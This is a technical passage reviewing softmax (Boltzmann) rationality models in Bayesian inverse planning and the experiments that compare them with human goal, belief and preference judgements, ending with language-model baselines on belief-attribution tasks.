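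Another derivation supposes the observer knows only that the agent's choices are, on average, within some tolerance of the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that softmax is then the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning the one that assumes the least beyond that fact, and that β falls as the tolerance grows. At the fork, an agent with β = 0.5 averages 0.54 units of cost above the best choice, and an agent with β = 3 averages about 0.005. The derivation gives an observer who knows nothing more a good reason to start with softmax, but it is not evidence that people's mistakes follow the rule.

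The softmax rule has plausible alternatives. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models, common in marketing research, in which a person misjudges the value of each option by a random amount and picks whichever seems best. As Pitis notes, with three or more options and independent errors, these models meet Luce's condition only if the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. With Gumbel errors, the models give the same choice probabilities as softmax.

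### What β means

The simplest reading of β is as a measure of how noisy the agent is, but it can also represent the resources the agent has for deliberation. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) takes this second reading and assumes that an agent with few resources falls back on its default choices, so a low β need not mean that the agent acts at random. The observer then multiplies each action's exponential by the default probability of that action. Suppose that the agent at the fork turns right 80% of the time by habit. With β = 0.5, it would go right 60% of the time even if it wanted A.

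β can also be negative. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe an agent at the negative extreme as "anti-rational", because it always selects the worst outcome. It is the planner that takes tea because it hates tea, and the observer rules it out by insisting that β is positive.

The size of β is meaningful only once the observer has fixed the unit of cost. If all the costs at the fork double, to 8 and 12, an agent with β = 0.5 behaves as an agent with β = 1 did before. The observer can therefore infer only the product of β and the scale of the costs from an agent's choices, as Pitis points out. The observer can't tell a careful agent with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake. In the first of Baker and colleagues' experiments, a β of 2.0 fitted people's judgements best. That value is per straight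 step in those mazes, so it can't be compared directly with one from a study that measured costs in seconds.

Adding the same amount to every cost, however, doesn't change the choice probabilities. The agent is as likely to take the wrong turn when the costs are 104 and 106 as when they are 4 and 6. An observer might reasonably expect people to care less about two extra minutes on a day's walk than on a trip to the corner shop, but the basic rule doesn't allow for this.

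### Assuming the wrong β

Suppose the agent wants A and its true β is 0.5, so it goes right 27% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 3 and sees it go right is 99.8% sure that it wants B. An observer who assumes the correct value is 73% sure of B, and so still favors the wrong goal, but with much less confidence.

Both observers always make the same best guess at a single fork with equal priors, but their choice of β matters once they have to act. Suppose a helper can ask the agent about its goal and lose 1 point, or guess and lose 10 points if the guess is wrong. A helper who assumes β = 3 expects to lose about 0.02 points by guessing, so it never asks, but it actually loses 2.7 points on average. A helper with the right β would ask. More observations reduce wrong guesses only slowly. After three forks, the agent has still taken more right turns than left 18% of the time, and the overconfident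 helper is then at least 99.8% sure of the wrong goal.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studied such errors in simulated grid worlds, where an observer inferred how much a person valued squares of different colours. The simulated people demonstrated a path, chose between two paths or stopped a robot partway. When they were very noisy, an observer that assumed β = 1 did much worse than one that first estimated β. The second observer made its estimate from feedback on four reward functions it already knew, collected five times for each, and did about as well as an observer that had the true value.

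Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. An observer that assumes a high β becomes confident quickly, and a single mistake by the agent makes the true goal look exponentially less likely. Assuming a lower β keeps more goals plausible, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when no good estimate is available.

That is sensible when there are few observations, but a low β is not always safe. Ghosal and colleagues argue that if the agent never makes mistakes, its true reward function is always among those that fit best, whatever β the observer assumes. This holds when the goals are mirror images, as at the fork, but not in general. The fork could also have a goal C, for which left costs 4 and right costs 10. An agent who wants A and never errs goes left on ten trips. An observer who assumes β = 0.5 expects an agent to slip 27% of the time if it wants A, but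 only 5% if it wants C. The ten left turns then favour C over A by about 14 to 1. An observer who assumed a very high β would expect no slips under either goal and would remain undecided. So underestimating β can also make an observer confident of the wrong goal, because the observer mistakes the agent's reliability for a sign that the two routes differ more in cost.

### How the rule expects agents to go wrong

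Whatever the value of β, an observer who multiplies the probabilities of separate steps also assumes that the agent's mistakes at different steps are independent. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) describe someone who has three routes to work and takes a longer one four days in a row. Such an observer, knowing the destination and the costs, still predicts the shortest route for day five with the same confidence as on day one, whereas most people would expect the longer route again.

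Repeated mistakes also distort the inference about the goal. If an agent goes right at the same fork on four trips, an observer with β = 0.5 becomes 98% sure that the agent wants B. But the agent may have chosen a direction on the first trip and stuck to it. In that case, the four turns provide only as much evidence as one, and the observer should be 73% sure. Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the softmax once, to the agent's whole policy, so that early actions help to predict later ones.

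Under this rule, large mistakes are also extremely rare. At β = 1, an error that wastes 1 unit is 37% as likely as the best action, one that wastes 5 is 0.7% as likely, and one that wastes 10 is about 0.005% as likely. This seems right for someone weighing the options, but less so for someone who isn't paying attention. Suppose an observer is 99% sure that a driver is going home and gives a 1% chance to the next town. The driver then passes the exit for home, which wastes 10 units if home is the goal. At β = 1, the observer's confidence that the driver is going home falls below 0.5%, because the rule gives almost no probability to missing the exit through inattention. If the observer had assumed instead that drivers miss an exit 1% of the time, however much it wastes, that confidence would be about 50%.

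Finally, the rule makes equally good actions equally likely, so the probabilities depend on how the observer counts the actions. Splitting the right-hand road at the fork into two lanes, each with the same cost as before, changes the observer's conclusions even though the agent and its goals stay the same. At β = 1, a left turn then makes the observer 93% sure of A rather than 88%, and a right turn makes it 81% sure of B.

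Bobu and colleagues tested this by showing people a grid with an obstacle in the middle and asking them to choose a path to the goal. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of participants chose the left. Other participants saw the same left-hand path but three similar ones on the right, all equally short. Softmax predicted that the share choosing left would drop to 23%, but it was 41%. Bobu and colleagues' own model, which gives a path less weight the more similar paths there are, predicted 47.5%. The result differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from theirs. However, this second group had only 37 people, so the extra paths may have had a modest effect.

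Economists have a related remedy for duplicates, the nested logit, in which the agent first chooses a group of similar options and then one option within it. The observer must decide which options belong together, which is easy for two lanes of one road but harder for the countless slightly different paths across an open field.

### Single actions or whole paths

So far the agent has made a new softmax choice at every step. An observer can instead apply the rule once to whole routes, so that a route becomes exponentially less likely as its total reward falls. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) compares the two versions using three equally good routes between two places. One route has its own road from the start, while the other two share a road before splitting. An agent that chooses step by step takes the separate route half the time and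 each of the others a quarter of the time, whereas an agent that chooses among whole routes takes each a third of the time. The step-by-step probabilities can also change on the return trip, because the roads then branch in different places.

This matters more when the routes differ in quality. The whole-path rule always makes the best route overall the most probable, but the step-by-step rule may not, because it compares only the alternatives at each junction.

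An observer can still apply the whole-path version one step at a time by replacing the cost of the best remaining route with a "soft" cost that takes every remaining route into account. At β = 1, having two equally good routes ahead instead of one lowers the soft cost by about 0.69, which doubles the weight on the step that leads to them. The whole-path version needs more care when actions have uncertain results, because an agent can choose its actions but not their results.

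Ziebart and colleagues compared the whole-path and step-by-step models on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS data. They fitted each model to a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the remaining 7,403. The whole-path model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the step-by-step model, a small but statistically significant improvement. The whole-path model also gave the drivers' actual routes a higher average log probability (−6.85 against −7.91), and the observer needs these probabilities to infer a destination.

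But the whole-path version makes the problem of duplicates worse. It predicted 23% in Bobu and colleagues' experiment, where a step-by-step version, with the agent choosing first between left and right, would have predicted about a half. The two results are compatible because two roads through a city can be separate options even if they begin at the same junction, whereas the three right-hand paths on the experiment's grid were minor variations of one route.

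### Inferring β along with the goal

An observer who doesn't know β can treat it as another unknown:

P(goal, β | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, β) × P(goal) × P(β)

The observer then sums this result over all values of β to find the probability of a goal. Ramachandran and Amir mention that, strictly speaking, their model should include uncertainty about β, but they keep β fixed for simplicity.

Suppose the observer thinks β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3, and the agent goes left at three forks and right at a fourth. With β fixed at 3, the observer would be more than 99.99% sure of A. But an agent with β = 3 would almost never mix its turns this way, whichever goal it wanted. An observer who infers both β and the goal therefore becomes 98% sure that β is 0.5, and only 88% sure of A. A still seems the likelier goal, but the one odd turn makes the observer trust the other three much less.

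The observer could not have learned anything about β from a single turn at the fork, because with equal priors on A and B the agent was equally likely to go left or right whatever its β. To tell a noisy agent from one with a different goal, the observer needs several actions or independent knowledge of the goal. The estimate of β also depends on which goals the observer considers. If the observer allows only a single fixed destination, the woman who suddenly turns and runs back must have a low β. An observer who also considers errands and changes of mind can explain the same turn with less noise.

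One value of β may not be enough even for one person. Ghosal and colleagues note that people may find it harder to demonstrate a task than to pick the better of two attempts, so they estimate β separately for each kind of feedback. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary with the situation, so an agent could be reliable on an open road and erratic at a confusing junction. This gives the observer more ways to explain a mistake, but also more numbers to estimate from the same actions.

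### Agents who are unsure of their surroundings

The costs so far assume that the agent knows the layout. If it doesn't, the observer needs the cost of each action given what the agent believes. The formal setting is a partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the full state of the world and has to act on probabilities. Finding the best plan in a POMDP is usually far too slow, so models of other minds often use a shortcut called the QMDP approximation, which comes from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. The observer works out the cost of an action in each state that the agent considers possible, as if the agent knew that state, and then averages the costs using the agent's own probabilities:

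Cost(action | goal, belief) = Σ P(state | belief) × cost(action | goal, state)

Suppose the agent at the fork wants A, but thinks there is a 20% chance of a blockage on the left that would raise the cost of going left from 4 to 10. The average cost of left is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2, while right still costs 6. At β = 1 the agent goes left 69% of the time instead of 88%. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of a blockage, left costs 7 on average and it goes left only 27% of the time. A right turn could therefore mean that the agent wants B, or that it wants A and expects a blockage, so the observer has to infer the goal and the belief together.

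If the agent doesn't know whether the road is blocked, the observer must average the costs over both cases before applying softmax. If only the observer doesn't know, the observer should instead calculate the probability of a left turn in each case and average those probabilities. With a 20% chance of a blockage and β = 3, an uncertain agent goes left 92% of the time. An agent who knows the state of the road goes left whenever it is clear, so the observer should expect a left turn about 80% of the time.

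*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach for a puzzle game in which a player searches boxes for the keys needed to reach one of four gems. The model represents the player's belief as a weighted list of possible key locations, and removes a possibility when the player sees that it is false. It then applies softmax to the averaged costs and infers the player's goal and beliefs from the moves.

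The QMDP approximation assumes that the agent's uncertainty will disappear after the next step, whatever the agent does, so it gives the agent no reason to seek information. Suppose two one-way roads lead to A, one costing 4 and the other 10, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Setting off at random costs 7 on average. Reading a signpost costs 2 and lets the agent take the right road, for a total of 6, which is the best plan. Waiting for one step costs 1 and the agent learns nothing, so the true total is 1 + 6 = 7. But QMDP assumes the agent will know the right road after waiting, which makes the total appear to be 1 + 4 = 5. An observer using QMDP with β = 1 therefore expects the agent to wait 61% of the time and read the sign only 22% of the time. With the true costs, the agent would read the sign 48% of the time.

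*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) describes this as a known tendency to undervalue actions that gain information. This tendency can mislead an observer about the agent's goal. If there is a bench beside the signpost, an observer who finds it improbable that anyone would walk over just to read the sign will conclude too quickly that the agent wants to sit down. The problem is smaller in the key-hunting game, because a player has to walk to a box to pick up a key anyway and finds out what is inside on the way.

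The QMDP approximation can also make exploring look too easy. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht) shows that QMDP never underestimates the value of the agent's position, so any error makes the agent's prospects look better than they are. Take the student who walks round a building to see which food truck is parked on the far side. Under QMDP, he would find out after one step and could turn back at once if his favourite truck wasn't there. In reality, he has to walk far enough to see the parking spot. An observer who used the approximation would underestimate how far he might walk for nothing, and so would also underestimate how much he must want that particular lunch to risk it.

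## Testing the assumption against human judgements

An infant's looking time can show that it did not expect a detour, but not how much more likely it considers one goal than another. Adults can rate how likely they think each goal is. A softmax planner combined with Bayes' rule also gives a probability for each goal, so researchers can check whether people's ratings change as they would if people assumed that agents act roughly efficiently.

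### From ratings to a correlation

In a typical experiment, people watch part of an agent's behaviour and rate how likely each possible goal is. The researchers give the same partial behaviour to a model and compare its posterior with the average rating. In the maze study by Baker and colleagues (2009), participants first picked the likeliest goal, then rated the others relative to it on a nine-point scale from "equally likely" to "extremely unlikely". The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to sum to one, which gave everyone equal weight in the average.

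The usual measure of agreement between people's ratings and a model's predictions is the correlation coefficient, r. It is 1 if the two lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relation. It does not depend on how steep the line is. Suppose people rate goal A at 10%, 50% and 90% in three scenes, and a model gives 45%, 50% and 55%. The correlation is 1, even though the model's predictions all stay close to 50%.

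A model with more adjustable parameters can also score higher just because it is more flexible. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues randomly split the scenes into two groups, fitted β and the other parameters to the first group, and calculated the correlation on the second. They repeated this many times and reported the typical result.

A high correlation with human judgements is weak evidence for a model if a simpler one does just as well. Researchers therefore compare the full model with ablations, which each remove one part of it, and with heuristics, which skip most of the reasoning about the agent's plans.

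### Goals in a maze

The first experiment in the 2009 study had 16 participants and 99 short animations. Each animation showed a dot moving through a room seen from above, 17 squares wide and 9 high, with goals marked A, B and C. A and B were always in the two right-hand corners, beyond a wall that rose from the bottom edge, while C could be in any of four places. The wall was either solid or had a gap in the middle. Each animation paused before the dot reached a goal, and the participants rated all three goals.

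The researchers compared four models. All of them use a softmax planner, but they allow different kinds of goals:

- M1 gives the agent one fixed goal, so it can explain a detour only as noise.
- M2 lets the agent change its goal after any step, with a probability called γ (gamma).
- M3 gives the agent one final goal but allows for a subgoal on the way. The prior probability of a subgoal depends on a parameter called κ (kappa).
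- H, for heuristic, considers only the latest movement and ignores the rest of the path. It is the same as M2 with γ set to 1.

The first three models correspond to the three explanations of why the woman turns and runs: she is moving erratically, she has changed her mind, or she had an errand to do. In the first experiment, M2 agreed best with the ratings, with β set to 2.0 and γ to 0.25. The table gives the cross-validated correlations for all three experiments.

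| Experiment | What participants judged | Participants | M1 | M2 | M3 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current goal | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2 | Its goal at an earlier point | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 3 | The route it would take next | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The most direct sign that people reason about efficiency comes from two animations that differ only in the wall. In both, the agent goes round the top of the wall and then turns towards B. When the wall is solid, the agent has no other route, and people rated A and B about equally likely to be the goal until the agent had passed the wall. When the wall has a gap, people rated B much lower while the agent was still going round, because an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. M2 predicts the same drop. Participants were reasoning counterfactually, judging the path against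 one the agent could have taken. Once the agent turned towards B, people quickly switched to B. Under M2, the agent most likely changed its goal.

H scored almost as well as M2 because all four models make similar predictions for most of the animations. Their predictions differ in the animations with a gap, when the agent has just gone round the wall and its latest step would suit A or B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B because the agent had ignored the gap, whereas H gives the two about the same probability. If the agent then stepped towards B, people switched to B, but M1 still favours A because it allows only one goal for the whole path. Only M2 matched both judgements well.

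The fitted values of β support the earlier point that an agent seems noisier when the observer considers fewer goals. M1 matched the ratings best with a β of 0.5, a quarter of M2's value, because M1 counts every change of direction as a mistake.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw each complete path and rated which goal the agent "had in mind" at a marked point along it. M1 and M3 do badly here because they assign one goal to the entire path, so their inferred goal is the same at every point, while people's answers changed from point to point. People's answers were also less certain than in the first experiment.

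In the third experiment, twenty-three people watched an agent travel to the same place up to four times. After each trip, they predicted whether it would go there directly or by a roundabout route from a new starting point. If the agent's earlier trips had all bent towards the same spot for no visible reason, people expected it to pass through that spot again. They were more confident when the detour was longer and when they had seen more trips. If a wall explained the bend, or the trips had no spot in common, they expected the direct route. M3 predicts this pattern. M1 always predicts the direct route, while M2 treats each bend as a change of mind and so predicts further arbitrary changes.

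No single model fit people's ratings best in all three experiments, which might suggest that the researchers could always find some set of goals to fit the ratings. Baker and colleagues answer that people may work out which kinds of goals are in play from the behaviour they see. To check this, they calculated how probable each model makes the agents' paths, without using the ratings. M2 gives the paths in the first two experiments the highest probability, and M3 those in the third, so the best model of the paths was also the best model of the ratings each time. Below first place, the two rankings can differ. In the second experiment, M3 gives the paths a much higher probability than H does, but it correlates far less well with people's ratings.

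### False beliefs and food trucks

The agents in the mazes could see everything. Baker and colleagues (2017) tested the model that also infers beliefs, which they call Bayesian theory of mind, on scenes like the one where the student walks round a building to look for lunch. In their first experiment, 16 people rated how much the student liked each of three food trucks and what he had initially thought was in the far parking spot. The display marked what he could see at each step.

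The researchers removed one part of the model at a time. A version called TrueBelief assumes that the agent always knows which trucks are there. Another, NoCost, assumes that walking takes no effort. They also built a motion heuristic that leaves out mental states and predicts ratings directly from whether the agent moves towards or away from each spot.

In the second experiment, 176 people used the path of someone looking for lunch to infer where three food carts were. They knew that he liked cart A best and C least, and that A and B might be closed. In one scene, he can see the north spot from the start, walks far enough to see the west spot, then comes back and eats at the north one. People overwhelmingly concluded that B was in the north, A in the west and C in the east. He passed up B in the hope of finding A, found A closed, and had no reason to look further, since only C was left.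 The model gives the same answer, although it was not designed for questions about hidden objects.

| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

NoCost is the most useful comparison for testing the principle of rationality, because it keeps the beliefs and desires but removes the agent's reason to be efficient. It loses some accuracy about desires and nearly all accuracy about beliefs. If walking takes no effort, the student might as well look behind the building whatever he expects to find there, so his detour is little evidence of what he believed.

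The motion heuristic did as well as the full model on beliefs. But the researchers fitted ten weights to the ratings, five of them for beliefs alone, and the heuristic's predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each. It was the worst of the four models on desires. For the second experiment it needed 48 new weights and still did much worse than the full model, which suggests that it had picked up regularities of one task that did not carry over to the other.

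The full model's 0.91 for desires mostly reflects its ability to predict how desires differ between types of behaviour. The scenes fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck, or looking behind the building and coming back. Within a type, people's ratings of desire barely changed with the layout, and the model's predictions for individual scenes were almost unrelated to those small changes (a partial correlation of 0.07). The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the model captures finer differences in desire. Beliefs varied more within each type, and the model predicted some of that variation (0.28).

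### Costs, rewards and choices

In these experiments, every step takes the agent the same effort, and the observer is assumed to know how much. Outside the laboratory, effort differs from person to person. Suppose a hiker doesn't fetch a box from the far side of a bog. She may not want the box, or she may hate bogs. If she later crosses the same bog to pick up a different box, the bog can't have been much of an obstacle, so she probably didn't want the first box.

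In *The Naïve Utility Calculus as a unified, quantitative framework for action understanding* (Jara-Ettinger, Schulz and Tenenbaum, 2020), participants saw astronauts crossing maps with different kinds of terrain, sometimes stopping to collect packages, and judged how costly each terrain was for the astronaut and how rewarding each package was. The model assumes that agents maximise reward minus cost, and infers both from the route. Its inferences closely matched people's judgements. The researchers also compared it with simpler variants and special-purpose heuristics on several other tasks, including predicting what an astronaut would do next and judging whether the astronaut knew what lay ahead. A conference paper on the same idea, *The naïve utility calculus*, reports that inferring costs and rewards together fits people's judgements better than inferring goals alone.

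An observer can apply the same logic to choices that involve no movement. Suppose someone either prefers chocolate to other sweets by 1 unit or has no preference. The observer thinks these equally likely and assumes a β of 2. If the person takes chocolate when there is one other sweet, the probability that they prefer it rises to 64%. If they take it when there are four others, it rises to 76%, because someone with no preference is less likely to pick the chocolate by chance.

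Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, asked participants to rank 47 choices, which differed in what the person took and passed up, by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular item. A model that inverts a softmax choice rule produced a similar ranking. In a second experiment, participants compared pairs of choices, and the model predicted a result that rival accounts could not explain. The third experiment is the most relevant to what "approximately rational" should mean, because participants did not expect others to choose the best option every time. People seem to assume that others choose fairly reliably but not perfectly, which matches a softmax rule with a moderate β.

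### Blocks and burritos

Two studies from 2026 applied the method to more everyday situations. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed et al., 2026) replaced the dot in a maze with a person rearranging toy blocks. In some trials, participants saw a hand grasping a block and judged which of two finished arrangements the person was aiming for. In others, they saw the starting and final arrangements and judged which of two first moves the person had made.

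The model represents the person's two arms, adds a little error to where the hands put things down, and simulates what happens to the blocks under gravity. Gravity matters because some efficient plans rely on it. For instance, someone who pulls a red block out from under two others can let those two fall into their final places without touching them. The model applies softmax once to each whole plan, as Ziebart and colleagues did for taxi routes, and uses the kinetic energy of the movements as the cost.

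The model's preferences correlated with those of 60 participants at r = 0.88. Shah and colleagues measured how strongly people favoured the more popular option in each trial, so to score well, a model had to predict which trials people found clear and which they found ambiguous, as well as which option they preferred. However, there were only 17 distinct problems, not counting copies in different colours, so the correlation has a wide conventional 95% confidence interval, from about 0.69 to 0.96.

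A version without the physics did significantly worse, as did heuristics such as choosing the arrangement that left the blocks the shortest distance to travel. A vision-language model given the same pictures also did worse. Although the researchers had not fitted the full model to response times, it predicted them too, as people tended to answer more slowly when it gave the two options similar probabilities (r = −0.54).

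Chen and colleagues tested the model described earlier, which adds social discomfort to physical effort, in six experiments with a total of 1,554 participants. Participants read short stories about two people, such as a pair at a food truck, and learned how close the two were or how much they wanted the food. Participants gave a rating, found out what the pair did, and rated again. The researchers compared the change in each rating with the change the model predicts.

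Participants drew different conclusions from the same action depending on what else could explain it. When two people bit into the same burrito, participants inferred a close relationship, but less strongly if the two were very hungry or the nearest knife was far away. If the story described them as formal acquaintances, participants inferred instead that they badly wanted the burrito. A version of the model without discomfort predicts almost no effect of the relationship. A version with only discomfort predicts that sharing implies closeness, but not that hunger weakens the inference.

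The full model's correlations with people's judgements were 0.991 for food when the relationship was known, 0.987 when people had to infer it, and 0.988 for other kinds of closeness, such as sharing a bed or confiding a secret. The ceiling was about 0.997, which is how well one half of the participants predicted the other. These figures are higher than any in the earlier studies partly because Chen and colleagues averaged over 16 stories before correlating. If a model overestimates the effect in one story and underestimates it in another, the errors can cancel out in the average.

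Some of their other checks are more demanding. They always predicted each story with parameters fitted to the other 15. They also applied the weights on desire, effort and discomfort from the food stories to the other stories, re-estimating only the parameters that describe the observer. The correlation fell only slightly, to 0.977. But after seeing where the model's predictions had gone wrong, they made one change to it, giving extra weight to the alternatives most relevant to the question. This change affects judgements about relationships and surroundings but not desire, so the results for desire are the better test.

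### What a high correlation can establish

In the 2009 study, the experimenters told participants that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species, that each was moving towards a goal, and that the aliens could pass through gaps but not walls. The results therefore can't show that people would have seen the dots as agents without being told. Baker and colleagues (2009) acknowledge this and describe deciding whether something is an agent as a separate inference.

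However, nobody told the participants that the aliens preferred short routes. They assumed this themselves, as the gap in the wall shows. The later studies told participants more in some respects. In the food-cart task, the experimenters told participants the order of the agent's preferences and that he would keep searching until he found the best open cart, so the task can't show whether people would have expected him to search so persistently without being told. Chen and colleagues' participants first read what makes a relationship formal or intimate, but had to use their own judgement about whatever the stories left out.

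A more serious limitation is that the experimenters designed most of the paths to make sense. In the 2009 mazes, the agent nearly always follows a short route to something, at least from one turn to the next. For the first food-truck experiment, Baker and colleagues (2017) produced 78 scenes and left five out of the analysis because they were inconsistent with a rational agent. That is reasonable for studying how people interpret sensible behaviour. But scenes that the assumption cannot explain are the most likely to show whether people keep it or drop it, and the correlations don't measure how people interpret those scenes.

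Efficient paths also make it hard to tell models apart. M2 and H, for example, use the same softmax planner and calculate the same costs for the latest step. H differs only in that it ignores the earlier steps, so comparing the two does not test rational inference against a shortcut, though it is often read that way. M2's advantage shows that people remember the path and expect goals to last, not that they expect efficiency. The evidence that people expect efficiency comes from the effect of the gap and from the failure of models like NoCost.

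The two Baker studies show that people expect agents to consider how much effort their actions take, but the experiments were not designed to test whether people expect agents to find the best plan in a difficult problem. None of the rival models in these studies has an agent that plans in a systematically poor way, such as by looking only a few steps ahead. In a small room with one wall, such a planner would often take the same route as a perfect one.

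The researchers also chose β to fit the observers' ratings rather than the agents' behaviour. This was unavoidable in the mazes, where the agents were drawings with no behaviour of their own to measure. The fitted β therefore mixes how reliable people think the agent is with how much they let each action change their minds. Chen and colleagues' model separates these by giving the observer its own parameter, which I will call α here.

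At the fork from the previous section, each left turn multiplies the odds on A by exp(2β), or by exp(2αβ) once α is included. An observer who assumes a reliable agent (β = 2) but updates cautiously (α = 0.25) therefore gives the same ratings as one who assumes an erratic agent (β = 0.5) and updates fully on each action (α = 1).

This ambiguity affects how to read the 2009 results. Between the first and second experiments, M2's best β fell from 2.0 to 0.5, and its best γ rose from 0.25 to 0.65. Baker and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in β. The instructions for the second experiment said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, which may have made the aliens seem more erratic. Judging an earlier moment may also have been harder, leaving people less sure of their answers. Taken literally, the γ values mean that the agent reconsiders its goal about every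 four steps in the first experiment and about two steps in every three in the second. It seems safer to treat both parameters as settings that make the model's confidence match people's than as measurements of what people believe about agents.

Fitting β does not account for the main results, though. Each experiment uses one value of β for all its ratings, and cross-validation tests that value on scenes that were not used to choose it. Baker and colleagues (2009) found that a broad range of values gave correlations close to the best. In the block study, the full model outperformed the version without physics at every temperature that Shah and colleagues tried. Changing β makes a model's inferences more or less confident, but it can't make a model without costs account correctly for a gap in a wall.

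Averaging participants' ratings can also hide disagreement between them. If half the participants are certain that the goal is A and half are certain that it is B, the average is 50% for each, which exactly matches a model of an undecided observer even though no participant was undecided. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this by fitting their model to each participant's changes of rating, although the correlations they emphasise still use averages.

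A close match also does not show that people carry out the model's calculations. Baker and colleagues (2017) say that their claim is about which conclusions follow from which evidence, not the steps people take to reach them. An observer might start with no view about the student's beliefs, work out from his whole walk what he wanted, and only then infer what he must have expected. This would take less computation than considering every combination of belief and desire at once, as the model does.

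The results also fit both main accounts of how people understand one another. Observers might have a theory that agents act efficiently, or they might imagine being in the maze and use their own planning, as simulation theory proposes. Baker and colleagues (2009) suggest that an experiment could distinguish these accounts by measuring how observers themselves plan in a maze, then testing whether inverting a model of their own planning predicts their judgements of others better than inverting a model of an ideal planner.

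It is unclear how far the findings extend beyond simple tasks. Baker and colleagues (2017) point out that walking to food is an ancient problem, which people may solve efficiently and expect others to solve efficiently too. They suggest that people may then carry this expectation into areas where others do not plan well. As evidence, they note that psychologists' demonstrations of irrational choices are often surprising, which would be odd if people already expected such mistakes. The suggestion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since a result can also surprise people because they had never thought about the problem. A direct test would be to show observers an agent making one of these mistakes and ask them what they think the agent wanted.

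## Language models on the same tasks: what the prompts say and how the answers compare

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can take most of the tests that people took in these experiments. Researchers describe a scene or show it in pictures, then ask the model for the same ratings. Often the language model is only a baseline to compare with people and with a planning model. In other systems it is part of the observer and may translate sentences, write the rules of a game or estimate how likely an action is.

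The assumption that agents are approximately rational can enter these systems in three ways. Programmers can code it into a planner, as with the softmax rule. They can state it in the prompt, the written instructions given to the language model. If they do neither, any expectation of efficient action has to come from the model's training.

An assumption is easiest to study when it is written in code, because researchers can change β or remove the costs and see what happens. They can also change a sentence in a prompt, but it is much harder to know what the model does with it. They cannot directly adjust an expectation the model absorbed in training, so they have to infer it from the model's answers.

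### Sentences about what a player believes

LaBToM, the model of the key-hunting game described earlier, implements its rationality assumption in a planner. Ying and colleagues tested it on 20 grid puzzles in which some of the four gems are behind locked doors. Each key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears, and the player may have to look for keys in two or three closed boxes.

The researchers first asked 42 people to watch the player and write ordinary sentences about the player's beliefs. A typical sentence was that the player thinks box 1 is most likely to hold a red key. For each puzzle, they chose five sentences about the player's current beliefs and five about the player's beliefs at the start. Two sentences in each set of five were deliberately implausible. Another 198 people then rated how likely each sentence was to be true, on a scale from 1 to 7, at several points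 along the player's path.

LaBToM uses a language model, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, only to translate each sentence into a formula about probabilities. In these formulas, "might" means that the player gives something at least a 20% chance, and "must" means at least 95%. Inverse planning then computes how likely the formula is to be true, given the player's moves. The language model isn't used to predict how the player would act, so what it learned about human behaviour has little influence on the ratings.

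The researchers put the same questions to GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024). The table shows the correlation between each model's answers and people's average ratings.

| System | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| LaBToM without planning | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| LaBToM with beliefs assumed true | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
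| GPT-4o, best prompt | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, plain list of moves | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best prompt | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The full model evaluates each move by the whole route to the gem, including any detour for a key. The version without planning instead uses the grid distance to the gem, which ignores walls and doors. It keeps the softmax rule and the way the player learns from looking into boxes. Its modeled player still tends to move closer to what it wants, but can't work out that it needs a key first.

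Suppose the player wants a gem behind a red door and walks away from it towards box 3. The full model can explain this by the player's belief that box 3 holds a red key. In the version without planning, the walk is a series of mistakes. It also gives no evidence about the boxes, because the distance to the gem is the same wherever the keys are. This is why that version does so badly on initial beliefs. It does better on current beliefs, many of which follow from what the player has just seen in a box. The comparison shows that people expect others to plan through intermediate steps. It doesn't test whether they expect purposeful movement, since both versions assume that.

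The size of the gap also depends on the measure. When the researchers used their own translations of the sentences instead of the language model's, the correlation with human ratings was 0.81 with planning and 0.47 without. But the average distance between predicted and human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was almost the same with planning (0.195) as without (0.200). LaBToM's ratings are near the ends of the scale more often than people's are, so they can rank sentences in roughly the right order and still differ from people's ratings. The version without planning often has no evidence either way, and its errors are probably smaller because its ratings stay nearer the middle.

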